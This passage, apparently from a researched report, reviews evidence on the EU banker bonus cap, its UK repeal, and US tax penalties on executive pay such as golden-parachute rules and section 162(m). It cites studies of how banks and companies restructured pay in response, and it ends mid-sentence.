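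The Commission says some supervisors did not end the old practice immediately, but by 2016 every member state reported that it had acted to correct the classification. The allowances that Sakalauskaite and Harris describe at British banks match the permitted design because they are tied to a role and banks adjust them when a person changes role.

### Pay near the limit at six British banks

Across the EU, average fixed pay per material risk taker rose in the years up to 2014 and variable pay fell, as Murphy had predicted. But the Commission noted that both trends began several years before the cap, and that fixed pay had also grown in importance in the United States and parts of Asia. Murphy cites a survey of 13 EU banks in which fixed pay for investment banking staff rose by 37% between 2007 and 2011. New criteria for identifying material risk takers took effect in 2014, so the averages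 before and after that year cover different groups of people. The Commission concluded that it could not clearly attribute the general shift to the cap, although the cap had probably caused it in individual cases.

Sakalauskaite and Harris avoid much of this problem by comparing individuals within the same bank. Their data come from six large British deposit-taking banks, which did not have to name their employees, so the researchers traced people from year to year by details such as job title, department and location. They followed about 60% of the records for at least three years, and their analysis of the cap uses almost 16,000 yearly observations.

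About 35% of these observations show a bonus above 100% of fixed pay, because most of the banks had adopted the higher limit. Only about 4% show a bonus between 175% and 200%. The researchers treated this group as the people the cap was about to constrain. They compared the change in this group's pay over the following year with the change for colleagues whose bonuses had been between 100% and 175% of fixed pay.

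People with large bonuses tend to get larger rises, and an exceptional bonus often shrinks the next year, so a simple comparison would be misleading. The researchers controlled for each person's previous pay, bonus ratio and pay growth, and for anything that affected a whole bank in a given year. The table shows the remaining differences in growth for staff near the 200% limit.

| Change over the following year | Difference from colleagues | Clear of chance? |
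|---|---|---|
| Fixed pay | 5 percentage points higher | Yes |
| Allowances only | 8 percentage points higher | Yes |
| Bonus | 2 percentage points lower | No |
| Total pay | 1 percentage point higher | No |
| Ratio of bonus to fixed pay | 12 percentage points lower | Yes |

These results are consistent. People in the top group had an average ratio of bonus to fixed pay of about 188%. An extra 5% of fixed pay lowers that ratio by about 9 points, and slightly slower bonus growth accounts for the rest of the fall. Their allowances grew by about £16,000 more than their colleagues' did, while their salaries grew by less than £600 more, a difference that could be due to chance.

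Promotions might produce a similar pattern, since a bank may promote someone after a very good year. Sakalauskaite and Harris reply that a promotion should raise total pay, and should do so through salary. The first point is persuasive, but the second is weaker because role-based allowances also change when someone changes role. Their test of the 100% limit provides better support. Staff just below that limit did not consistently see faster growth in fixed pay than colleagues on either side. The limit did not apply at most of these banks, so this is what one would expect if the cap caused the changes near 200%.

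The timing of raises also supports part of Murphy's forecast about salaries. Fixed pay is not supposed to depend on performance, yet it rose faster after years in which a person's bonus had been very large relative to their fixed pay. A bank that does this rewards past success with a permanent raise. Murphy also expected banks to cut allowances after bad years, but the study did not examine whether they did.

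The yearly cost was small. The group near the limit was largest in 2017, at 181 people. Their fixed pay would have grown by about £22,000 more per person than that of similar colleagues, or roughly £4 million in total across the six banks.

### What a comparison within banks cannot detect

The cap may have affected more people than the 4% near the limit. The data begin in 2014, when the rule was in force and banks had already introduced their allowances. Someone whose bonus was four times salary in 2013 could appear in 2014 with a large allowance and a ratio of 150%, and would count as unconstrained even though the cap had changed their pay. The evidence for the year the cap was introduced covers top executives across the EU. Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2018) found that these executives' fixed pay rose and their variable pay fell.

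The method also misses any change a bank made for everyone at once. If a bank had responded to the cap by shrinking its whole bonus pool, or by raising fixed pay for all its material risk takers, pay would have changed for people near the limit and their colleagues alike, and the comparison would show no difference. Colleagues at 170% may also have had raises to keep them clear of the limit, in which case the true effect is larger than the estimate.

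The estimate for total pay has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points either way, so the cap could have slowed total pay growth by almost 3 points a year, or raised it by 4, without the effect being detectable. The researchers also left out people in the year they joined or left a bank, and could follow only those who stayed for three years. The data therefore cannot show whether the cap drove able staff away, as Murphy predicted. In 2016 the Commission found no concrete evidence that it did.

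### When regulators lengthened deferral

In 2016 British regulators made banks defer part of some senior staff's bonuses for longer, and the same banks adjusted again. The minimum deferral rose from three years to seven for the most senior managers and to five for some other senior staff, and stayed at three for the rest. Because the change affected only some people in each bank, Sakalauskaite and Harris could use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a rule with the change in a similar group that was not.

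Total pay rose about 3% more for the affected staff than for the others. The extra pay may compensate them for the longer wait and the greater risk of losing the money. The researchers estimate that, at an interest rate of 4%, lengthening the deferral period from three years to seven costs someone with half their bonus deferred about 1.75% of the bonus, so the wait alone does not explain the rise.

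The evidence that banks raised pay to compensate staff is weaker than the evidence that they shifted pay near the bonus limit. The affected staff were more senior, and some may have been promoted in 2016, when a new regime that made top managers personally accountable also began. That regime did not cover the five-year group, whose pay still rose by almost 4% more than that of unaffected staff. For the seven-year group, the result depended on how the researchers treated the very highest earners.

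Banks could also soften the rule more cheaply by deferring less of each bonus. Many had been deferring more than the legal minimum of 40% or 60%, and they now cut back the excess. The table covers 778 people who appear in the data in every year from 2014 to 2017.

| Share of bonus deferred beyond the minimum | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff whose minimum period rose to seven years | 12.8% | 6.9% | 8.5% |
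| Staff whose minimum period rose to five years | 3.8% | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| Staff whose minimum period stayed at three years | 4.5% | 3.5% | 2.6% |

For the most senior group, the extra deferral nearly halved in 2016 and recovered only slightly the next year. These figures are approximate because the researchers had to infer from each person's deferral whether the 40% or the 60% minimum applied. Some results also lost statistical significance when the researchers left out one bank at a time, perhaps because some banks reduced the extra deferral while others raised pay.

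Deferring a smaller share of bonuses offset only part of the new rule's effect. In 2015, banks deferred about 70% of the average bonus in the most senior group, generally for three to five years. In 2016, they deferred 64%, but for seven years.

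## Did the bonus cap make banks safer, and what changed when the UK lifted it?

The EU capped bonuses to reduce risk-taking. *Compensation Regulation in Banking* (Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner, 2023) reports no fall in risk at the banks the cap affected most, but describes its evidence as "only suggestive". After the UK lifted its cap in October 2023, senior bankers' pay rose faster at British banks than at EU banks. British banks' shares also became more sensitive to market movements, but the measures most closely tied to the risk of a bank failing hardly changed.

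### Executives above the limit in 2013

For the 2020 revision of *Effectiveness and (In)Efficiencies of Compensation Regulation* (2018), Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner read the pay reports of 45 large EU banks in 14 countries from 2010 to 2016. They recorded the largest bonus each executive director's contract allowed, which is the figure the EU rule limits. In 2013, 24 executives at nine banks had contracts that allowed bonuses above 200% of fixed pay. The researchers compared them with executives whose contracts already complied, and expected a bigger effect the further someone was above the limit.

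| Yearly average per executive | Above the limit in 2013: 2010–13 | Above the limit in 2013: 2014–16 | Within it: 2010–13 | Within it: 2014–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pay | €1.56m | €2.44m | €0.89m | €0.97m |
| Bonus received | €2.49m | €1.70m | €0.27m | €0.32m |
| Largest possible bonus | €6.77m | €4.38m | €0.85m | €0.76m |
| Share who left | 3% | 19% | 8% | 11% |

Fixed pay and bonus together came to €4.05 million for the affected executives before the cap and €4.14 million after it. To estimate what the new contracts were worth, the researchers multiplied the largest possible bonus by the share of it that people usually earned, then added fixed pay. They detected no change in this expected pay, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a loss of several hundred thousand euros a year for a typical affected executive.

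Murphy predicted that the most able bankers would leave. The departure rate jumped, but this group was small, with two departures before the cap and eleven after it. Colonnello and colleagues trace the increase to chief executives of banks with below-median profitability. The best-paid and most experienced executives were no more likely to leave than others. Of the 101 executives who left across the whole sample, only 27 moved to another executive post.

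Boards may have begun to rely more on firing executives to discipline them, because they could no longer take away much pay after a bad year. The researchers tested whether departures became more sensitive to poor results at the affected banks. The results pointed in that direction, but could have been due to chance.

### Risk at the affected banks

To measure risk, the researchers gave each bank a score equal to the average distance of its executives above the limit. They then compared listed banks within the same country and year, which left 30 banks in seven countries. For each 100 percentage points of distance, they found these changes after 2013:

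- The cost of insuring against the bank's default, over and above the cost for its government, rose by about 36%. This estimate rests on 17 banks.
- The bank's beta rose by 0.14. Beta measures how strongly a share moves with the market: a share with a beta of 1.5 tends to fall by 15% when the market falls by 10%.
- The share of its market value that the bank would be expected to lose in a severe crash rose by 3.7 percentage points.

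Share returns and their volatility did not clearly change. Neither did a measure of how much one bank's distress endangers the whole system.

These increases are relative to other banks; market risk fell in both groups, but less at the affected banks. Their raw average beta fell from 1.59 to 1.35, while that of the other banks fell from 1.56 to 1.24. The difference between these declines could easily be due to chance, and it becomes clear only in comparisons of banks within the same country.

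De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Deregulating Banker Pay*, doubt that the cap's introduction in 2014 was a good test of its effects. At EU banks outside the UK, the average bonus was already well below 100% of fixed pay, so most of them had little to change. Comparisons with US banks are hard to interpret because the euro area was still recovering from its debt crisis and US banks faced new rules of their own. Executives' contracts may also be a poor guide to traders' incentives.

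The first two objections have less force against the main comparison, which is between individual executives inside the EU whom the cap constrained and those it did not. Colonnello and colleagues used the 25 largest US banks only as a check, and the results were similar. The results also held without British banks. Banks that held a lot of debt from Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain showed no comparable rise in risk, which suggests that the debt crisis was not the cause. But when the researchers left out banks that governments had rescued, the rise in systemic risk mostly lost its statistical significance.

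A harder problem is that the nine banks were already larger on average and had chosen to offer very large bonuses. Any shock that hit big, internationally active banks after 2013 could therefore look like an effect of the cap. The study gives good reason to doubt that the cap reduced risk, but much weaker reason to believe that it increased risk.

### Fixed pay as insurance

Colonnello and colleagues theorise that risk rose because fixed pay insures bankers against their own bets. Suppose an executive earns a salary of €1 million and a bonus of €3 million, and can take a gamble with a 65% chance of doubling the bonus and a 35% chance of losing it. Success would raise total pay from €4 million to €7 million, and failure would cut it to €1 million. A cautious executive, who would dislike a halving of pay as much as they would enjoy a doubling, would refuse the gamble.

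Now suppose the bank complies with the cap by paying €2 million in salary and €2 million in bonus. The same gamble leads to total pay of €6 million or €2 million. The possible gain is smaller, but the worst outcome is half of normal pay instead of a quarter, so the same executive accepts the gamble.

In *Study on Europe's top bankers*, Koetter argues that pay that doesn't depend on success "acts like insurance". He wants the EU to abolish the cap and make bankers' pay more transparent instead.

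The evidence for this mechanism is thin. The researchers looked for other explanations and found no clear increase in the weight of fixed costs or in bad loans, which would have suggested that bankers had stopped monitoring borrowers. They did find that a larger share of executives' pay had become safe, but this only reflects the rise in fixed pay and doesn't connect it to any decision. Nor did the affected banks clearly change how much they relied on deposits or how much they lent to companies or other banks. Laboratory experiments can directly test how a pay contract affects risk-taking, which isn't possible with banks' financial accounts.

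### The repeal

The UK kept the cap when it left the EU in January 2020. The British government had already complained that the cap weakened clawback and raised fixed costs. Critics also argued that the cap made it harder for London to compete for staff with New York, Singapore and Zurich, and De Angelis and colleagues describe this argument as crucial to the repeal.

Boris Johnson, then prime minister, ruled out lifting the cap in June 2022, while living costs were rising sharply. On 23 September, the government of his successor, Liz Truss, announced that it would abolish the cap as part of the "mini-budget", a package of tax cuts that set off turmoil in British markets and helped to end her premiership within a month. The plan to lift the cap remained in place, and after a consultation the two responsible regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority,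 confirmed the removal on 24 October 2023. It took effect on 31 October.

Banks could now set their own ratios. In August 2024 Barclays told staff that senior bankers could earn bonuses of up to ten times their base salary, up from twice. For a banker with fixed pay of £400,000, that raises the maximum bonus from £800,000 to £4 million. Not everyone wanted the change, and one senior dealmaker at a European bank told a reporter that "fixed allowances have been good to us".

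### Pay after the repeal

De Angelis and colleagues compared pay at eight British banks with pay at 34 banks in the EU, where the cap still applies. They used difference-in-differences, comparing 2022, before the repeal, with 2024 and 2025, after it. They left out 2023 because some banks adjusted pay as soon as the UK lifted the cap. In the table, an asterisk marks an estimate that could easily be due to chance.

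| Change relative to EU banks | Top managers | Other senior managers | Other material risk takers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pay | −15.4% | +5.9%* | +10.7%* |
| Variable pay | +32.1% | +24.2% | +23.0%* |
| Total pay | +18.7% | +16.6% | +14.3%* |
| Total pay per person | +$2.49m | +$0.75m | +$65,000 |
| Variable pay as a share of fixed pay | +95 points | +24 points | +6 points* |

The percentages are differences in logarithms, which only approximate percentage changes when the changes are this large. Converted to ordinary percentages, top managers' variable pay rose by about 38%, fixed pay fell by about 14%, and total pay rose by about 21%. The increase in total pay is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. The evidence that pay shifted from fixed to variable is much stronger.

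The 2025 figures are also incomplete. When the researchers wrote, seven British banks but only six EU banks had published theirs, so the comparison for that year covers a small part of the original group.

British banks that had relied most on bonuses before the cap returned to them most strongly after the UK lifted it. De Angelis and colleagues split the banks by their ratio of variable to fixed pay in 2013. After the cap was lifted, top managers' ratio rose by 141 percentage points at banks that had been above the median and by 69 points at the rest. The paper's conclusion gives the first increase as almost three times the second, but these estimates make it about twice. Fixed pay fell by 27% in the first group and by 9% in the second, though the 9% fall could be due to chance.

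The researchers attribute this to a "bonus culture" that survived almost ten years of regulation, but a bank's line of business could also explain it. The British banks in the study include Barclays and HSBC, but also two building societies, Nationwide and Yorkshire, which specialise in savings and mortgages. Banks with large trading operations had the same reasons to pay big bonuses in 2024 as in 2013. Under either explanation, the cap had limited big bonuses without removing the demand for them.

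### Risk and value after the repeal

De Angelis and colleagues found little sign that British banks became more likely to fail after the cap was removed, as they should have if it had been stopping bankers from taking dangerous risks. The cost of insuring against default did not clearly change relative to EU banks, although for contracts of up to five years it began to drift upwards in early 2025. Tail risk, the size of losses on a share's worst days, did not clearly change either. The researchers suggest that stricter rules on capital and liquidity since the financial crisis limit what bankers can do, or that such risks take longer to appear.

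Beta and leverage did rise. Beta, which averaged 1.42 for British banks, was about 0.32 above its starting point after the government's announcement in 2022 and about 0.22 above it after the formal repeal. Leverage, the share of assets that a bank funds with debt, was up by 0.6 percentage points after the announcement and 0.8 after the repeal. Shareholders' money funds only about 6% of these banks' assets, so the 0.8-point increase replaced roughly an eighth of that money with debt.

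De Angelis and colleagues offer an explanation for why only market risk would rise. Bonuses and share options reward managers for gains more than they punish them for losses, which makes volatility attractive. But managers who dislike risk prefer the kind they can offset in their own portfolios, and they can bet against the market as a whole but not against their own bank. They therefore take on more market risk without adding risk specific to their bank.

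The timing fits this explanation poorly, because beta and leverage both rose well before any banker received a bonus above the old limit. Managers may have acted in anticipation, as the researchers suggest. But the announcement came on the same day as the mini-budget, and they calculate beta from the previous twelve months of share prices, so the turmoil of autumn 2022 affected their beta figures for about a year.

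The researchers reply that the increase lasted longer than the turmoil. They also labelled random sets of banks "British" 1,000 times, and the increase for the actual British banks was among the largest. The result is therefore unlikely to be chance, but the test cannot rule out another shock to Britain, because the banks in each random set did not share a country. Only six British banks had share prices to study.

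The findings on the cap's introduction and its repeal are also difficult to reconcile. Colonnello and colleagues found that beta rose, relative to other banks, when the cap was introduced, while De Angelis and colleagues found that it rose when the cap was lifted. If fixed pay insures bankers and makes them bolder, the repeal should have lowered risk at the top, where fixed pay fell. If bonuses make them bolder, the cap should have lowered risk in 2014. Both effects could exist and dominate at different times, but it is at least as likely that one or both studies picked up the effect of something other than pay.

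Supporters of the repeal expected it to make British banks more valuable by letting them design contracts as they liked and hire better people. De Angelis and colleagues found no significant effect on share returns, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out a gain of more than 20 percentage points or a loss of about 50. Profitability clearly worsened relative to EU banks, with return on equity (profit as a share of shareholders' money) falling by 2.6 percentage points.

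### Why would pay rise when the cap went?

Sakalauskaite and Harris had found no detectable slowdown in total pay growth for British bankers close to the limit. If banks had fully made up for the cap, removing it should have changed the form of pay but not the amount. De Angelis and colleagues attribute the increase in pay to the competition for staff that Thanassoulis modelled. A cap can hold down pay across a market even though each bank restructures its contracts to keep its staff satisfied.

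Suppose a trader works for a large, safe bank, and a smaller rival is willing to bear a cost of up to £2.2 million a year to hire her. The rival would owe her salary even in a year that threatened to ruin it, so it counts each pound of salary as costing £1.30 and each pound of bonus as costing £1. Without a cap, it can offer her £2.2 million, all in bonus. If her bonus is capped at 200% of her salary, at least a third of the offer has to be salary. Each pound then costs the rival at least £1.10 on average, so the most it can offer is £2 million.

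Her own bank only has to match that, so it keeps her by restructuring her contract to pay a fixed £667,000 and a bonus of £1,333,000. No one has cut her pay to punish her, but she earns £200,000 less than she would without the cap. Once the cap is lifted, the rival can offer £2.2 million again and her bank has to respond.

The comparison within banks that Sakalauskaite and Harris made would miss this, because colleagues further from the limit also receive weaker offers from outside.

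In the example, shareholders benefit from the cap because a pound of salary is assumed to cost the trader's own bank no more than a pound of bonus, which saves the bank £200,000. If a pound of salary cost both banks £1.30, her bank would bear £2.2 million with or without the cap, and the trader would lose without anyone gaining. In Thanassoulis's model, larger banks benefited from a different rule, a cap tied to the balance sheet.

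De Angelis and colleagues support the competition argument with what happened to pay after the cap arrived in 2014. Pay per employee fell by about 10% at British banks and 19% at other EU banks, relative to 13 US banks. It is hard to attribute this to the cap, because the fall was larger in the countries where the researchers say the cap constrained few banks. The figures also cover all employees, only a small fraction of whom are material risk takers. The paper reports pay in dollars, and the euro and the pound both fell against the dollar in the years after 2014, which would make European pay look smaller if the estimates use converted figures.

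The raises after 2023 also fit poorly with the argument about competition for staff. That competition should be fiercest for traders and dealmakers, most of whom are below senior management. In 2011 their bonuses averaged about 260% of fixed pay, compared with 200% for senior managers. But the clearest increases after the repeal went to senior managers. The researchers suggest that contracts for senior people may adjust faster.

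Higher pay also cannot explain much of the fall in profitability. British banks in the study had on average about 47 senior managers and 583 other material risk takers. Even if every senior manager had gained the $2.49 million that top managers did, the extra cost, including $65,000 for each of the other risk takers, would be about $155 million a year per bank. The average British bank had around $66 billion of shareholders' money, so this would lower its return on equity by less than a quarter of a percentage point. Something else explains most of the 2.6-point drop, and may also explain the flat share prices.

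De Angelis and colleagues argue against the idea that powerful executives simply used the repeal to award themselves more, because top managers' fixed pay fell and the increases reached well beyond the boardroom. The fall in fixed pay is a good argument for top managers, but the next group down gained bonuses with no detectable fall in fixed pay.

Part of the increase may also compensate managers for the uncertainty of bonuses. For example, a manager who gives up £150,000 of salary and values each pound of uncertain bonus at 80p needs £187,500 of bonus to be as well off as before, so total pay rises by £37,500. On a package of £2 million this is less than 2%, far below the measured increase. Competition remains a plausible reason for the rest, but two years of pay data from eight banks are not enough to confirm it.

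### The European Commission reopens the pay rules

The EU still has its cap but has begun to reconsider the rules around it. The European Commission's *Competitiveness of the Banking Sector and the Single Market in Banking* (2026), a policy paper of 17 July, argues that banks' competitiveness depends partly on being able to attract and reward skilled people in a global market. The Commission says it is assessing possible changes to the pay rules for material risk takers. It wants to cut unnecessary complexity, deal with "unintended effects on pay structures", prevent distortions in competition for specialised staff and adapt the rules to systemic risks. It says any new rules should still give no incentive for excessive risk-taking.

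On bankers' pay, the Commission promises only to "assess" the matter. The passage does not mention the bonus cap by name or propose its repeal. Elsewhere in the paper, the Commission promises proposals, for example on how banks account for their software and on pay at investment firms, which have separate rules.

Banks raised fixed pay in response to the cap, but the evidence that the cap drove talent away is weaker.

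Changing the cap would also take time. The limit is part of a directive, so the European Parliament and the member states would have to agree to amend it. In June, Euronews' *EU plans banking reform by early 2027 to unlock billions in investment* (2026) gave the timetable for the wider reform. In September, Wilkes's *EU's plan to get competitive faces big legislative hurdles* (2026) reported that the package was large, controversial and perhaps too loosely defined to produce results quickly.

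## What did tax penalties on executive pay change?

US tax penalties changed the form of executive pay, but there is little evidence that they held down the amount before Congress widened them in 2017. Many companies paid above the limits and accepted a larger tax bill. Others paid executives in forms the law exempted, such as stock options.

### The golden-parachute penalty of 1984

A golden parachute is a payment that an executive receives when another company takes over their employer. Members of Congress concluded that these payments blocked some takeovers that would benefit shareholders, encouraged others that would harm them, and diverted part of the purchase price to executives. In 1984 Congress introduced two tax penalties, which Doran (2022) explains in *Executive Compensation and Corporate Governance*.

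An executive's base amount is their average yearly taxable pay over the five years before a takeover. If the takeover triggers payments of at least three times the base amount, everything above the base amount is an "excess parachute payment". Section 280G of the tax code stops the company from deducting the excess from its taxable profit. Section 4999 charges the executive a 20% tax on the excess, on top of income tax.

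Crossing the threshold is expensive because the penalty also applies to much of the payment below it. In Doran's example, the executive has a base amount of $10 million and pays income tax at 40%.

| Parachute payment | Surtax | What the executive keeps |
|---|---|---|
| $29.9 million | None | $17.9 million |
| $30 million | $4 million | $14 million |
| $40 million | $6 million | $18 million |

An executive who could have $29.9 million would therefore keep less after tax from any larger sum below about $40 million. If the payment is $30 million, the company also loses its deduction on $20 million, which costs it $4.2 million at the current 21% corporate tax rate.

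Some companies limited the payment to 299% of the base amount, and Doran accepts that this is broadly what Congress wanted. Others exceeded the threshold and reimbursed the executive for the surtax (a "gross-up"). The reimbursement is taxable and counts as a parachute payment, so in the example the company has to pay another $10 million to cover a surtax that started at $4 million. Doran puts the grossed-up payment at $75 million, but that figure also covers the executive's ordinary income tax and applies the surtax to the whole payment.

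Reasonable pay for work done after the takeover is not a parachute payment, so companies also labeled the money a consulting fee in some agreements. Occasionally the executive did very little consulting in return.

Doran cites research by Kevin Murphy showing that many companies first adopted golden parachutes after the penalties became law. The law may have made a payment of just under three times base pay look respectable. But takeovers gave executives a reason to want protection even without the law, and Doran cites no comparison with companies the law didn't cover. The spread of gross-ups is better evidence of an effect, because they reimburse executives for the surtax and would have no purpose without it. By 1999, most golden-parachute agreements included a gross-up.

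Under a gross-up, the executive keeps the money and the penalty is paid by shareholders, whom Congress meant to protect. Doran sees the same weakness in the 20% surtax Congress introduced in 2004 on deferred pay that breaks certain rules. Executives at the energy company Enron had withdrawn more than $50 million of deferred pay in the weeks before its bankruptcy. Doran expects that executives of a failing company would still withdraw their money early and have the company cover the surtax.

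### The $1 million limit and its exemption

By the early 1990s, critics complained that executives received large salaries regardless of performance. In 1993 Congress passed section 162(m), which stopped public companies from deducting more than $1 million a year in pay for the chief executive and each of the next four highest-paid executives. At the 35% corporate tax rate of the time, a dollar of pay above the limit cost a company 54% more after tax than a deductible dollar.

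The limit did not apply to pay that depended on performance. A company that paid its chief executive a salary of $3 million lost $700,000 in tax savings, but it lost nothing if it paid $1 million in salary and $2 million as a qualifying bonus. Legislators expected companies to make this switch, but it would serve their purpose only if the exempt pay really depended on performance.

The Tax Adviser's *How the 2017 tax overhaul changed Sec. 162(m)* (2018) lists the steps that were required to qualify for the exemption. A committee of independent directors had to choose the performance measures, shareholders had to approve them, and the committee had to set objective goals within the first 90 days of the year. At the end of the year, the committee had to certify that the executive had met the goals.

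Although the procedure was demanding, companies could set easy goals. Doran notes that Treasury regulations accepted a goal of "maintaining the status quo or limiting economic losses". Boards also kept much of their discretion, because they could reduce a bonus below the amount set by the approved formula, though they could not raise it. Many used an "umbrella" plan, with a generous formula to satisfy the tax rules and a second set of measures to decide the actual award. For example, the formula might entitle the chief executive to 2% of profit, or $5 million. The board could then reduce the award to $2 million, and the company could deduct the full $2 million from its taxable income.

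Stock options qualified even more easily. An option gives an executive the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. It counted as performance pay if that price was at least the market price on the day of the grant and shareholders had approved the plan. The reasoning was that such an option pays only if the share price rises. But a share can rise with the market while the company falls behind its competitors. Suppose an executive is granted options to buy a million shares at $50, the market price at the time. If the share price rises 20% to $60 while competitors' shares rise 40%, the executive still gains $10 million.

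The Treasury tried to stop companies from lowering the purchase price indirectly. Its final regulation, published in the Federal Register (1995), disqualified an option if the company paid dividends on it only when the executive exercised the option, because the payment effectively reduced the purchase price. Some companies then evaded the price condition by backdating grants. If a share was worth $40 last month and $50 today, a company could date the grant to last month, set the purchase price at $40, and give the executive a built-in gain of $10 a share.

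The law also didn't cover pay that an executive received after leaving the company, and Doran thinks this omission was probably a drafting mistake. So a company could postpone part of an executive's pay until retirement and then deduct that part in full.

### Salaries near $1 million

The $1 million limit restrained salaries close to it. Rose and Wolfram (2000) used data on nearly 1,400 public companies in *Regulating Executive Pay* and found that salaries bunched near $1 million. They suggest that boards converged on the limit as a focal point. Perry and Zenner identified 25 companies that cut an executive's salary from above $1 million to below it, and 23 of them gave section 162(m) as the reason.

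Hall and Liebman (2000), in *The Taxation of Executive Compensation*, estimate that the rule slowed salary growth by about 0.6 percentage points a year for an executive on $1 million, compared with one on $500,000. A simple comparison of raises exaggerates the effect. Between 1993 and 1998, the median executive who started with a salary below $500,000 had raises of 8.5% a year, while the median executive who started above $1 million had none, but lower salaries had also grown faster in the year before the rule took effect. The estimate allows for this earlier difference, but it is uncertain because Hall and Liebman had only one year of data from before the rule.

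The limit may also have raised pay at some companies. Harris and Livingstone found in 2002 that companies paying their chief executives less than $1 million increased cash pay after the law passed, perhaps because Congress had in effect declared $1 million acceptable.

Salaries were still bunched around $1 million in 2016. The Tax Adviser reports that 27% of chief executives had salaries above $1 million that year, and more than 80% of those salaries were $1.5 million or less. Some salaries would have gathered at $1 million without a tax rule because it is a round number, but that is unlikely to explain all of the bunching. Nearly all the companies that Perry and Zenner identified gave the tax rule as their reason for cutting salaries.

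A change in 2007 provides a separate test. New disclosure rules had altered the list of executives whose pay companies must report, and the tax authority confirmed that chief financial officers were exempt from the limit. Balsam, Evans and Yurko found that companies then raised their chief financial officers' fixed pay, which suggests that the limit had been restraining it.

### The mix of pay

Researchers agree less on whether the rule moved much pay from salary into performance pay. Hall and Liebman found a small shift. Perry and Zenner found that bonuses and total pay became more sensitive to share returns, as Congress had intended. Rose and Wolfram found little evidence that pay became more sensitive to performance at the companies the limit was likely to affect, and little effect on bonuses or option grants.

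The effect may have been weak partly because companies could qualify pay they were already awarding for the exemption. About three-quarters of the companies Rose and Wolfram studied qualified some of their pay, according to *Does the Tax Code Influence CEO Compensation?*, a 2000 summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. A board that already paid large bonuses only had to write down a formula and put it to a vote. Doing so may have changed the board's discretion, but not the proportion of pay that came from bonuses. Murphy and Oyer found in 2004 that some companies replaced discretionary bonuses with formula-based ones.

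None of the three main studies found that the limit reduced total pay. In Hall and Liebman's data on chief executives, total pay rose faster after 1993 for those near the limit, by about 15 percentage points a year on their measure. This is weak evidence that the rule raised pay, because the baseline is a single year and share prices boomed in the years that followed. Rose and Wolfram found no significant effect on total pay in either direction.

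Many companies simply paid the penalty. The Tax Adviser estimates that large US companies paid more than $126 billion in non-deductible compensation between 1994 and 2016 and gave up over $22 billion in tax savings. When shareholders sued directors for wasting deductions, they lost because courts held that a company has no duty to minimize its taxes.

### The growth of stock options

By 2000, stock options made up more than half of chief executives' pay at the largest companies. Several scholars, including Murphy, attribute much of the growth in the 1990s to the exemption. In *The Politics of Pay*, Murphy and Jensen (2018) describe the rule as part of a longer history of regulation driven by a belief that executive pay is inherently excessive. They argue that such regulation tends to have costly unintended effects.

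The growth started well before 1993, which weakens the claim that the exemption caused it. Hall and Liebman report that the median chief executive received no yearly option grant until 1985. They also calculate that the general tax treatment of options gave options an advantage over cash of only about $4 per $100 of pay. That figure excludes the deduction a company lost on salary above the limit, which was worth $35 per $100, but few executives had salaries that high. In 1993, only 35 of the 3,137 executives whom Hall and Liebman could follow for five years earned more than $1 million in salary.

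Hall and Liebman think that pressure from large investors was more important. Between 1980 and 1994, the share of the median company's stock owned by institutions such as pension funds rose from 19% to 49%. In 1994, companies with 10 percentage points more institutional ownership tended to give their chief executives about 2 points more of their pay in options. At that rate, the rise in institutional ownership would explain about 6 points of a 23-point increase in options' share of pay. But this is only a correlation, and investors may have preferred companies that already used options.

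Accounting rules are another possible explanation for the growth in options. Until the mid-2000s, companies did not have to record most options as an expense, which made their reported profits higher. When that changed, companies began granting more restricted stock, shares that an executive cannot sell for some years, than options. The tax exemption for options lasted until 2017, and restricted stock did not qualify for it unless the award depended on a performance goal. If tax had been the main reason for granting options, companies should have kept favoring them. The exemption may still have helped options spread in the 1990s, but it did not start or sustain their growth.

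### What happened when Congress closed the exemption

The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act, passed in December 2017, removed the exemption for performance pay starting in 2018. If the exemption had been increasing performance pay, removing it should have reduced that pay. Congress had created the exemption to tie pay to performance, but now wanted less performance pay. A House committee argued that the exemption had led executives to focus on quarterly results at the expense of long-term success.

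The act also cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%, which affected the cost of all pay. The table shows what one dollar of pay costs a company after tax.

| Type of pay | Before 2018 | From 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of executives outside the rule | 65 cents | 79 cents |
| Covered executive's performance pay above the limit | 65 cents | $1 |
| Covered executive's salary above the limit | $1 | $1 |

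The tax reason to prefer performance pay over salary disappeared, and some companies responded immediately. Netflix moved pay from performance bonuses into salary, and Arrow Electronics ended a bonus plan it had designed for the exemption. The bank Renasant told shareholders that performance awards would remain a substantial part of its pay.

Most companies made no detectable change at first, according to De Simone, McClure and Stomberg (2019), in *Examining the Immediate Effects of Recent Tax Law Changes on the Structure*. The new rule applied to financial years that began in 2018 or later, so a company whose year began in January was subject to it six months earlier than one whose year began in July. De Simone and colleagues compared the change in pay between the 2017 and 2018 financial years at the two kinds of company and found no difference in salary, performance pay or total pay.

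This could mean that companies had too little time to adjust, or that they were waiting for guidance on contracts signed before 2 November 2017, which kept the old tax treatment. De Simone and colleagues tested both explanations. Health insurers had lost the exemption in 2013, with no protection for existing contracts, and their chief executives' pay did not change relative to chief executives' pay at other companies. Chief executives hired in 2018 could not benefit from an old contract, yet their mix of pay resembled their predecessors'. De Simone and colleagues concluded that companies choose performance pay mainly for reasons other than tax.

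Albuquerque, Babenko and colleagues (2025), in *When the Tax Break Breaks*, reached the opposite conclusion using a longer comparison. In the May 2026 version, they follow pay for three years before and three years after the reform. They group companies by how much performance pay the chief executive had received beforehand, because the companies that had paid the most stood to lose the largest deductions.

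A stricter comparison also included executives below the top five, whom the limit had never covered. It measured how the pay gap between the chief executive and these colleagues changed at the more exposed companies, relative to the less exposed ones. Any effect the reform had on a whole company, such as through its lower tax rate, should cancel out.

| Change after the reform | More exposed companies against less exposed | Same, using executives below the top five |
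|---|---|---|
| Performance pay | 38–42% lower | 33% lower |
| Other pay | 8–15% lower | No clear change |
| Total pay | 17–23% lower | 14.5% lower |

Chief executives' total pay still rose by 15–24% at the more exposed companies, compared with 32–46% at the others.

The pay that disappeared did not come back as salary, in contrast to what happened at banks under the EU cap. Albuquerque and colleagues explain this with a model in which the chief executive receives a salary and a share b of the company's value. The company's best choice is

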